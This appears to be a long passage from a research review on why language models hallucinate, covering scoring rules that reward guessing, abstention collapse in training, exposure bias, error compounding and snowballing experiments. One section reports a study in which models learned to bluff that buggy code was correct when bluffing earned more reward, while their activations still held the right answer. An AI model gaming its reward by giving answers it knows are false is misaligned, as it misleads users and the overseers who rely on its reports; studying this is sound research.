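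On SimpleQA, the OpenAI model o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made more than three times as many errors. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini first, with −4.8 points per 100 questions against −56.2. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower accuracy without that instruction came from declining questions, not from knowing less.

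### An experiment with stated scoring rules

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether scoring rules would favour a method that reduces hallucination. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of the time. In this method, a model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

They first asked the questions without mentioning how they would score the answers. The published scores imply these results, give or take a point or two for rounding:

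| Model | Correct / wrong / no answer, alone | Correct / wrong / no answer, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check reduced errors for every model but also reduced accuracy, because some of the answers it removed were correct. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it.

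Next, the researchers added the scoring rule to each question, a method they call an open rubric. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. It also helped at penalties of 3 and 9. Without the check, all four models had negative scores at those penalties, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the model's answers were right. In nearly every case, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough.

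Telling the models about the penalty also improved their scores without the check. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without announcing it, GPT-5 scored 0.05 and Grok 4 scored 0.02. When they announced it, GPT-5's score rose to 0.18 and Grok 4's to 0.22. The check improved scores even under the unannounced penalty, so a developer could favour the check by penalizing errors without announcing the penalty. Announcing it also lets the model adjust its own answers.

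Kalai and colleagues report that the method also helped by one or two points when the stated penalty was 0. Abstaining is pointless at that setting, so they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The gain therefore doesn't show that a method that makes models abstain can improve accuracy.

The experiment shows that the choice of score can decide whether a hallucination-reducing method looks like an improvement. It doesn't show that accuracy scores made the models guess, because the researchers only prompted finished models. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the questions even though most leading benchmarks penalized doing so, which suggests that developers don't train only for leaderboard scores. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so models that behave well when given one may not do so on ordinary questions.

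### Training on the scoring rule

Kang and colleagues had already tested the training side of the argument in 2024, on a much smaller scale. They used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Llama 2 7B, with a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The versions differed only in the reward for abstaining, which was −3 in the first and 0 in the second. A blind guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the first version guessed more and the second abstained more.

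Even with a penalty for errors, a model may not learn the right threshold for answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) shows how it can learn to refuse everything. Suppose a model gains 1 point per correct answer, loses 3 per error and gets 0 for abstaining. If it answers every question and is right 60% of the time, it averages −0.6 points per question, so training makes it answer less. Ideally it would abstain only when its confidence is below 75%. But the decision to answer depends on parameters that all questions share, so training can suppress good answers along with bad ones.

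Che and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model doesn't prevent this collapse. If the model answers with probability q, both the reward's effect on q and the pull back towards the original model contain the factor q(1 − q). This factor is 0.25 when q is 50%, but only about 0.01 when q is 1%, so neither can change q much once the model has nearly stopped answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from negative values towards 0, so the training curve appears to show progress.

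In an experiment, within ten training steps, the rule made a language model with 1.5 billion parameters stop answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a larger model later began to recover. The theorem doesn't fully cover ordinary transformers, so it is still unknown how often models stop answering solvable questions in large-scale training. Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question and report its confidence, and rewarding it when that confidence is accurate. After training, a separate rule can withhold low-confidence answers.

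Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards for answers that nobody can check. Their models judged whether a Python function was correct. A model that answered "buggy" earned a reward r only if it also gave an input that made the function fail. The answer "correct" always earned b, which was no larger than r, even if the function had a bug.

Suppose a model receives reward r for finding an input that makes a buggy program fail, and reward b for bluffing that the program is correct. If its attempts to find a failing input succeed with probability p, claiming a bug earns pr on average, so bluffing earns more reward whenever b is greater than pr.

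One model found a failing input in 73.5% of its attempts, so bluffing would earn more on average if the rewards were equal. In seven experimental settings, no run that began with pr greater than b ended in near-constant bluffing. Rewarding "buggy" too generously caused the opposite error. When pr was three times b, two models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. In a related logic task, the researchers could still read the right answer from the activations of a model that had learned to bluff, so its false answers didn't come from a lack of information.

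### Measured rates in 2026

Benchmarks now often report errors and refusals separately. AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions, counts incorrect answers as hallucinations and does not penalize refusals. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many correct answers as incorrect ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. In 2026, the company listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43.

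Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, the model answered about 24% incorrectly and gave no full answer to about 9%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to nearly three quarters of the questions it did not answer correctly.

On version 1.1 of the test, Artificial Analysis reports the highest accuracy, 79%, for Claude Fable 5.2 and the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, for two versions of Gemini 4. A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. The small model LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest rate, 8%, and in the earlier results the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest, 1%. A model of that size can't know many of the answers, so it must decline most of the questions.

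Developers' own reports describe the same trade-off. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web search. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Anthropic also checked whether Claude Opus 5's stated confidence matched its actual uncertainty, and found a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. This check also catches lucky guesses, which a test that only marks answers right or wrong would count as successes.

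## Exposure bias: when a model must continue its own text

Singletons, learned associations and rewards for guessing can explain why a model gives a false date. A longer answer adds another possible cause, because the model must continue from its own text, including its mistakes. During training with teacher forcing, it continues only text from the training corpus. This mismatch is called exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) traces concern about it to Bengio and colleagues (2015) and Ranzato and colleagues (2016). Ranzato and colleagues suggested that exposure bias makes errors accumulate.

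The toy corpus of birthdays shows how one wrong token can lead to an unfamiliar context. Suppose each date now consists of two tokens, a number and a month. The corpus gives Chen's birthday as 3 May, but the model samples "14" after "Chen's birthday is". None of the eight sentences contains "Chen's birthday is 14", so no training example shows what should come next. The nearest patterns conflict, since "14" always precedes "March" in the corpus and Chen's name always goes with "May", and either month would make the date false.

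The error may affect only that sentence, because the model can still write a correct sentence about Dalia next. But if it goes on to name the people who share Chen's birthday, the wrong date will probably make the new sentence false too.

### Why errors can grow with the square of the length

Researchers first analyzed the effects of such mistakes in imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied programs that learned to play a racing game and Mario Bros. Recordings of a good driver mostly show the car in the middle of the road. After one steering error, the program may be at the edge, where it has few examples to copy.

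Let ε be the probability of a mistake at each step as long as the program has made none so far, and let T be the number of steps. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short derivation for this case. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and it spoils that step and all the later ones, which is T − t + 1 steps. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore

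Σ (T − t + 1) ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ ≤ ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≤ εT²

If mistakes have no effect on later steps, the expected number is only εT. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the two cases differ greatly:

| Steps, T | Wrong steps if mistakes have no later effect | Wrong steps if the program never recovers | Upper bound, εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

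Most tasks fall somewhere between these extremes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove that the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They start with the expert acting at every step, then let the program take the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each change adds at most u times the probability that the program errs at the new step, so all T changes together add at most uTε. u is small if an expert driver could get back to the middle of the road within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if one mistake ruins the rest of the race, which makes the bound quadratic again.

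The bound also requires ε to be the program's error rate in the situations it gets itself into, whereas teacher forcing reduces the error rate only in situations from the expert's recordings. So even when recovery is possible, the program must also have learned how to recover.

Later theory gives mixed answers on whether quadratic growth is avoidable. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no learning method can avoid it in every task, even if the program may ask the expert for advice during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that growth is only linear in length when the program uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, trains with the logarithmic loss, and imitates an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. Writers don't always choose the same next word, and for experts who vary their actions, the result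 requires an additional condition similar to the ability to recover.

They also assume that some setting of the parameters reproduces the expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) drops this assumption and compares the trained model with the best one its design allows. It proves that, under any next-token prediction objective, the trained model's error can exceed the best model's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to length. No existing network reproduces human writing exactly, so researchers have to measure how much errors accumulate in text.

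### Measuring accumulation in text

Arora and colleagues applied the imitation-learning bounds to language models by treating the context as the situation, the next token as the action and the human writer as the expert. A human writer's probabilities can't be observed, so they substituted a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. They tested the smallest standard GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, by having it continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens each, up to a total length of 512 tokens.

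At each token, they measured how far the model's probabilities diverged from the substitute expert's. The average divergence on human-written contexts gave ε, and the sum over the model's own contexts gave the total error. Without accumulation the total would be εT, and in the worst case εT². They found that it grew faster than length, with a curve they describe as nearly quadratic. Greedy decoding produced 61% more error than εT, sampling at temperature 1 produced 39% more, and sampling at temperature 1.2 produced 25% more. (A graph in the same paper puts the figure for greedy decoding above 70%.)

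These figures confirm that errors accumulated, but far less than in the worst case. An excess of 61% makes the total about 1.6 times εT, while the upper bound for a text of several hundred tokens is several hundred times εT. The substitute expert also learned by teacher forcing, so its probabilities may be a poor standard in strange contexts.

Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, does not measure this accumulation. It is e raised to the average loss per token on text the model has not trained on. People wrote that text, so the model makes every prediction from a human-written context, and the score does not depend on how well it continues text containing its own mistakes. In the experiment, the logarithm of perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with the average error on human-written contexts, but at only 0.40 with the error per token on contexts the model generated.

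Arora and colleagues suggest that accumulated errors may cause hallucination, but in their samples, the decoding setting with the least accumulated error still produced false text. With greedy decoding, the continuation of a passage about the American Civil War kept repeating one sentence about a blockade. Sampling at temperature 1.2 gave the least excess error and the text they judged most coherent. Its continuation of the same passage was less repetitive, but it described General Grant being arrested at a fictitious "Battle of Camp Amish".

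### Self-recovery

An earlier experiment had found that errors hardly accumulated. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave a transformer trained on Wikipedia either a human-written passage or one it had written itself, and compared the continuations. If errors accumulate, the continuations of the model's own text should be clearly worse than those of human text, and the gap should widen as the passage gets longer.

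On standard scores for quality and variety, the gap was about 1% or less. It didn't widen noticeably as the passages grew from 20 to 60 tokens, and passages of up to 100 tokens gave similar results. On a scale from 0 to 5, people rated the continuations 3.61 on average when they followed 60 human-written tokens and 3.59 when they followed 60 of the model's own.

The model could also handle much worse contexts than it would normally produce. When He et al. shuffled the words of the human-written passage, one quality score worsened by 6 to 10%, but the effect shrank as the model generated more text. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it counteracts exposure bias.

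The two experiments do not directly conflict, because Arora and colleagues used much longer texts and compared probabilities, while He and colleagues mainly scored the wording. Neither experiment measured truth, and a model can return to normal-looking prose after an error while still writing falsehoods. In one sample that He and colleagues print, the model continues its own text about Frank Headlam, an air vice marshal born in 1914, with a claim that he flew large numbers of Mitsubishi Zeros, which were Japanese fighters. The sentence is fluent and roughly on topic, so it counts as recovery by their measures.

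Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argues that the problem is poor generalization, not teacher forcing itself. Training a model to maximize the probability of a text requires showing it true contexts, because each factor in the chain rule depends on the true preceding tokens. A model that matched the training distribution perfectly would generate each context as often as it occurs in that distribution, so there would be no mismatch between training and generation. Exposure bias can therefore only amplify the effects of an imperfect fit.

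A very good fit limits the problem regardless of length. Suppose the model's average loss on a whole text is K nats above the minimum. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that the model writes a given kind of text then differs from that kind's share of the training distribution by at most √(K/2). If K is 0.02, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. But for a 300-token text, K = 0.02 requires an average excess loss below 0.0001 nats per token. With an excess of 0.01 nats per token, K is 3 and the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 100%.

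Exposure bias also can't explain the first error in an answer, because the model has made no earlier mistake to build on. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had generated little text before it gave a wrong birthday for Adam Kalai.

### Translation outside the training domain

If exposure bias amplifies a poor fit, it should do the most harm on unfamiliar material. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* tested this with transformers trained to translate German medical texts into English. Like the model Müller and colleagues trained, these transformers hallucinated far more often on other subjects.

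To see why, the researchers had the model assign probabilities to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar subjects, it gave the correct translation clearly higher probabilities only for the first few tokens. After that, the random sentence's tokens received similar probabilities because they followed naturally from the tokens before them. A wrong start could therefore lead to an entire wrong sentence without any further improbable choices. For example, the model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it." Instructions for medicines often contain phrases beginning "Do not", and the German source had too little influence to correct the rest of the sentence.

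The researchers then trained the models further with minimum risk training, in which the model produces several translations of each sentence and training shifts probability towards those closest to a human translation. The model thus learns from text it has generated. The share of hallucinations on unfamiliar subjects fell from 35% to 29% for one version of the model and from 33% to 26% for another, so most of the hallucinations remained. The drop supports the view that exposure bias was partly responsible, although minimum risk training also rewards different qualities from ordinary training, which might explain some of the improvement.

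Results from beam search also make it less likely that an unlucky early token was the main cause. Beam search keeps several partial translations at each step and picks the one with the highest overall score at the end, so it is less committed to its first choices than greedy decoding. With ordinary training, the hallucination rate of the second version rose from 27% with greedy decoding to 39% with a beam of 50, so the wider search often found hallucinated sentences that the model scored above the good translations. Minimum risk training reduced these rates to 24% and 32%, but the rate still rose with the wider beam.

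### Does every long answer fail?

In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that autoregressive models are "doomed" because their errors compound. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, summarize the argument as follows. If each token has a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that an answer of T tokens is entirely correct is

(1 − ε)ᵀ

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is entirely correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 tokens, the probability is about 0.004%.

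This argument doesn't depend on exposure bias, though people often link the two. It assumes a constant error rate and counts the answer as lost at the first mistake, so nothing that happens afterwards matters. A person filling in a form with 100 boxes and a 1% risk of error in each would have the same 37% chance of getting everything right. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on three assumptions: that every token carries the same risk, that errors are independent, and that the model cannot recover from them.

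**Equal risks.** Many tokens are easy to predict from grammar or from the words just before them. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore propose separating the k "key" tokens, such as those that state facts, from the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_non)ᵀ⁻ᵏ

Concentrating the errors in a few tokens does not help by itself. If 10 tokens out of 100 each have a 10% risk and the others have none, the average risk is still 1%, and the probability of a correct answer is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, which is slightly lower than before. What matters is how the number of key tokens grows with the length of the answer:

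| Growth in key tokens | Key tokens in 1,000 | Probability that all 1,000 tokens are correct |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 100 | 0.003% |
| With the square root of length | 32 | 3% |
| With the logarithm of length | 15 | 21% |
| No growth | 10 | 35% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect the number of key tokens to grow slowly, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured the three quantities in their formula together on one benchmark. Their main evidence is a 2024 finding that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. If that share is constant, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, and the probability still falls exponentially with length. The growth probably depends on the task. A long explanation of one idea may contain few risky choices, while doubling the length of a biography usually adds more facts.

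Real errors tend to cluster rather than occur independently, since some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its questions and has a 2% risk of error per token on the other half. The average risk is still 1% per token, but 57% of 100-token answers are entirely correct, compared with 37% if every token had a 1% risk.

**No recovery.** A wrong step in a calculation does no harm if the model corrects it before giving the answer. If the model corrects nine out of ten errors, the risk of an uncorrected error falls from 1% to 0.1% per token, and the chance of a correct final answer after 100 tokens rises to 90%.

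The same formula can support an optimistic conclusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange it to find how many steps a model can complete before its chance of success drops to a chosen level s:

H = ln s / ln(1 − ε)

With an error rate of 1% per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. With a rate of 0.1%, it has the same chance of completing 693. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete.

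### What happens on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models got the first step right almost every time. But the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

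Accuracy fell from turn to turn, even though the researchers judged each addition independently of whether the previous total was right. The growing length of the conversation or the mistakes in it could have caused the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct. They became less accurate as the share of errors rose, although the conversation was no longer. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and found that increasing model size did not remove it.

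This is direct evidence that a model's errors can lead to more errors, but exposure bias may not be the whole explanation. A list full of wrong sums is a sign that its writer is careless, so even a perfect model of human text should predict more wrong sums after it. A model that continues the list with more wrong sums may therefore be predicting well.

Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to simply continue a pattern, or that the models may have worked out each turn separately, since their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason first, which supports the second explanation.

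Reasoning also let models complete many more steps in one turn. Without it, none of the models shown could reliably add more than about six numbers at once, while GPT-5 with reasoning added 2,176 with an accuracy of at least 80%. By LeCun's formula, that corresponds to an uncorrected error rate of about 0.01% per step. The task supplied all the numbers, so the result doesn't mean that a model could state 2,176 obscure facts as reliably.

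### When a model's own words count as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a different problem, which more data and a better fit would not remove. Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who has been told where the prize is and always opens the right box. In the recordings, the box the expert opens always contains the prize.

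Now the model has to choose without being told where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of 50% and picks box 1 at random. It then predicts with certainty that box 1 holds the prize, because in its training data the chosen box always held the prize. The correct probability is still 50%. The error comes from treating its own random choice as if an informed expert had made it, which Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. Unfamiliar context doesn't explain the error, since the model has seen "box 1" many times and has learned the recordings perfectly.

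In a longer example, the effect outweighs evidence from the world. A model chooses repeatedly among five slot machines, after learning from an expert who picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Suppose the model picks machine 3 and wins nothing. Compared with any other machine, the odds that machine 3 is the best should fall to a third of what they were. But if the model also treats its own choice as the expert's, it multiplies those odds by six, because the expert is six times as likely to pick a machine when it is the best. Together, the two updates double the odds in favour of the machine that lost. In one simulated run, the model chose machine 3 in 19 rounds out of 20 and won five times, although machine 1 was the best.

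In theory, the remedy is for the model to learn from the results of its choices but not from the choices themselves. In the notation of causal inference, it should condition on do(a), meaning that it set the action a itself, instead of on a. Its estimate of where the prize is then stays at 50% until the box is open. This requires knowing which facts influenced the expert's decisions, which can't be learned from recordings of the decisions alone.

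Text has the same structure, because people who write down a date usually know it. After "Goran's birthday is 3 May", a human author will probably treat the date as settled, for instance by describing a party in early May. If a model has sampled the date at random, the sentence contains no information about Goran, but the model then makes the same predictions as if an informed person had written it. The model may therefore become more confident in a guess because the guess is now in its context.

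*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) demonstrates the problem with a game in which a program must open a padlock. The program learns from recordings of experts who know the code and get it right on the first try. It correctly sets the part of the code that never changes, guesses the rest, and then acts as though the lock were open.

Ortega and colleagues expect this to have little effect on language models when the prompt already contains the relevant information, and a large effect when the prompt is ambiguous and the model can't find out more. Today's chat formats mark which text came from the user and which from the model, so post-training could in principle teach a model to give its own earlier statements less weight. One way to test whether it has done so is to let a model give a false answer and then ask it to justify that answer.

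## Experiments on false claims that lead to further false claims

In 2023, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factorization. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a separate conversation, the same model correctly rejected 13 as a factor. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press et al., 2023) collects many such cases and calls the pattern snowballing, in which one false statement leads the model to make others that it would otherwise avoid.

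False claims can also occur together because a topic is hard. A model with little information about an actor may get both the actor's birthday and school wrong, even if neither error affects the other. The clearest way to separate the two explanations is to change the first claim, keep everything else the same, and see whether the later claims change.

### Justifying a wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. When a model answered wrongly, they took the false claim from its explanation and asked the model about that claim in a new conversation. GPT-4 gave these results:

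| Question | Right answer | Wrong answers | False claims GPT-4 rejected when asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Always yes | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Was there ever a US senator from this state who attended this college? | Always no | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Do these 12 flights connect these two cities? | Always no | 88.4% | 94.3% |

ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 60% of the questions wrongly and rejected 67% of its own false claims. In the conference version of the paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added a Llama 2 model, which rejected 94% of its own.

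GPT-4 and ChatGPT began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, so they almost always answered before writing out any reasoning. Checking whether a large number is prime can take more computation than a transformer performs before producing its first token. If the number is prime and the model has already written "No", any factorization it gives to support that answer must be false, because a prime number has no factors other than 1 and itself.

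In this narrow sense, the first error causes the second, but the design probably exaggerates the percentages. Every question in a set had the same right answer, so a model that habitually gave the other answer would have a very high error rate. The extracted claims were also all false, so a model that tended to say "no" would seem good at recognizing its mistakes. And because the questions invite an unsupported first word, the results don't measure how often snowballing happens in ordinary text.

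Zhang and colleagues removed most of the errors by adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions, which led the models to reason before answering. Out of 1,500 questions, GPT-4's wrong answers fell from 1,251 to 58, and ChatGPT's from 902 to 141. In 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors, it still made a false claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. The instruction prevented most first errors, but a model that made one still tended to follow it with further false claims. Today's reasoning models reason before answering without being told to.

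### Planting a false sentence

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies, altered facts in the opening sentence, and let the model continue from both the original and the altered versions. In one case they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943.

The changes lowered the accuracy of the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%. The second sentence was 92.0% accurate after the original opening and 91.5% after the altered one. All the text after the first sentence was 90.8% and 91.2% accurate, respectively, so the planted errors had almost no effect on the accuracy of the rest of the biography.

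This experiment does test causation, but only for mild errors. Most of the facts in the altered openings were still true, and an actor's later career depends little on whether he was born in 1942 or 1943. By contrast, a wrong "No" determines which conclusion the explanation has to support.

Accuracy still fell with length, from about 94.5% when the researchers asked for 100-word biographies to 90.5% when they asked for 500 words. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this is mainly because the model runs out of facts it has learned well. When it wrote 400 words on a person's early life and 400 on their career in separate answers, 86.0% of the facts were correct. The figure was 88.3% when each 400-word answer was split evenly between the two topics. Accuracy on a person's career also stayed near 92.5% regardless of how much text about their early life came before it.

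Errors in neighbouring facts had a correlation of only about 0.1, and errors in facts further apart had almost none. The calculation compares each fact with the average for its own biography, so differences between famous and obscure people don't inflate the correlation.

Earlier errors have more influence when they bear directly on the next answer. *Pigeonholing* (2026) studied this with difficult multiple-choice science questions, after a wrong answer from the user or the model had appeared in the conversation. It reports that more than 75% of seven open models' wrong answers repeated an earlier mistake. Chance alone would give about 33% if the conversation contained one of three wrong options. The models also became more confident after an answer appeared in the conversation, even if it was wrong, as would be expected if they treat an earlier guess as evidence.

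### Do bigger models snowball more?

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that bigger models are less reliable because their mistakes snowball faster. The argument starts from the disagreement between a model and a stronger one, which Chakrabarti calls the oracle. For each possible next token,

δ = ln p_M − ln p_O

Here p_M is the probability that the model gives the token, and p_O is the probability that the oracle gives it after the same text. Suppose the two models continue "Chen's birthday is", and the correct date is 3 May:

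| Date | Model | Oracle | Disagreement δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May | 60% | 80% | −0.29 |
| 14 March | 30% | 19.9% | 0.41 |
| 22 October | 10% | 0.1% | 4.61 |

δ has an average of 0.41 and a variance of 2.05 when weighted by the model's probabilities. Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk". It is high here because the model sometimes picks a date to which the oracle assigns almost no probability. The average of δ² equals the square of δ's average plus the variance, and the variance's share of this total grew from 31% in the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 49% in the one with 14 billion.

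Once a false claim began, the model's uncertainty halved within a token, while its disagreement with the oracle, a stronger model, took about three to five tokens to halve. A model can therefore have low uncertainty while its output still differs from what a stronger model would predict. This disagreement does not always mean the model is wrong, since the oracle can be wrong or can word the same claim differently.

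**The rise in false claims over an answer.** Chakrabarti had models write long answers, and a Claude model with web search checked each claim. The table gives results for the Qwen3 family on LongFact++, a set of questions on many subjects. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Parameters | False claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | Implied rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
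| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

The largest model's error rate more than doubles over the course of an answer, but ends at 28%, well below the smallest model's starting rate. The larger model is therefore the better choice for a user who wants accurate answers. Bigger models are less reliable only if reliability means the relative increase in error rate within an answer.

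That measure also favours models that start badly. A rate of 63.0% can rise by at most 59% before it reaches 100%, so the smallest model could not have matched the largest one's increase. Odds don't have this ceiling. In Chakrabarti's statistical fit, the odds of a false claim grow by a factor of about 1.5 over the course of the smallest model's answers, 2.7 for the model with 4 billion parameters and 3.1 for the largest. Larger models still get worse faster on this measure, but most of the difference appears among the smallest models.

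On two other sets of prompts, the 32-billion model was slightly less accurate overall than the 14-billion one. On one set, 65% of its claims were supported, compared with 67% for the smaller model. On the other, the figures were 37% and 42%. The sets had only 64 and 48 topics, so this is weak evidence that the larger model is less accurate.

None of these figures establishes that early errors cause later ones. A model that states its best-known facts first would show the same rise.

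Chakrabarti compared claims that followed a false claim with claims that followed a true one, using only answers that contained both kinds. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the next claim was false 80% of the time after a false claim and 74% of the time after a true one, a relative risk of 1.08. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rates were 50% and 29%, a relative risk of 1.71.

Using only mixed answers removes topics that the model gets entirely right or entirely wrong, but an answer can still have easy and hard parts. Suppose a biography has a section on a career, where 10% of the claims are false, and an equally long section on childhood, where 50% are false. Even if no claim influences another, the next claim within a section is false 43% of the time after a false claim and 24% after a true one. The relative risk is 1.78, higher than any Chakrabarti measured in mixed answers from the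 full set of prompts.

Chakrabarti also changed how the models generated text. When the oracle strongly favoured a token to which the model gave too little probability, a program adjusted the model's probabilities over the next few tokens. This adjustment reduced the variance of δ while keeping its average fixed. In six models from three families, it removed 35% to 74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer. The rate of false claims fell from 60.6% to 39.4% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, and from 45.7% to 11.9% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

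These percentages are probably too high, because Chakrabarti tried several strengths and timings and then reported the best result for each model, and four of the six models had only 20 to 23 answers. The method also needs a stronger model running alongside, so Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper limit, not a practical technique. Increasing the variance did not help those four models, which suggests that the improvement came from more than disturbing the text.

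The reason the method works is less clear. In the birthday example, halving the variance while keeping the average fixed cuts 22 October from 10% to 5%, but it also cuts the correct date from 60% to 30% and raises 14 March to 65%. Chakrabarti acknowledges that the method discards good departures from the average along with bad ones.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't demonstrate snowballing. The program acted on 16 to 48 tokens per answer, so it could have prevented each false claim separately.

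In a narrower experiment, Chakrabarti intervened only on the text between two consecutive false claims, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. But the experiment included only cases in which the second claim was false, so regenerating those claims would make some of them true even without the intervention. In mixed answers from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, only half of the claims after a false one were false. Regenerating the second claim at random might therefore fix about 50% of them, while the intervention fixed 33% to 39%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, random regeneration might fix about 40%, while the intervention fixed 50% to 52%.

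### Identical prompts with different outcomes

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers, complete each of 61 prompts 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. Because the completions being compared share a prompt, differences between topics can't explain why some are true and others false. For 27 prompts, the model produced at least two correct and two hallucinated completions. For example, it continued "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with the correct Naypyidaw three times and with Yangon 17 times.

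In 23 of the 25 prompts analysed, the correct and hallucinated completions diverged at the first generated token. Akarlar interprets this as an early commitment to a true or false path. In the Myanmar example, however, the first token already begins the answer, so the completions diverge at the error itself, not at an earlier mistake that led to it.

Akarlar then copied the network's internal vector at one layer from a hallucinated completion into a correct one, and vice versa. Each test used 24 trials per layer, three for each of eight prompts. At the most effective layer for each direction, copying made a correct answer false in 87.5% of trials but made a false answer correct in 33.3%. Across all layers, the averages were 68.5% and 16.0%.

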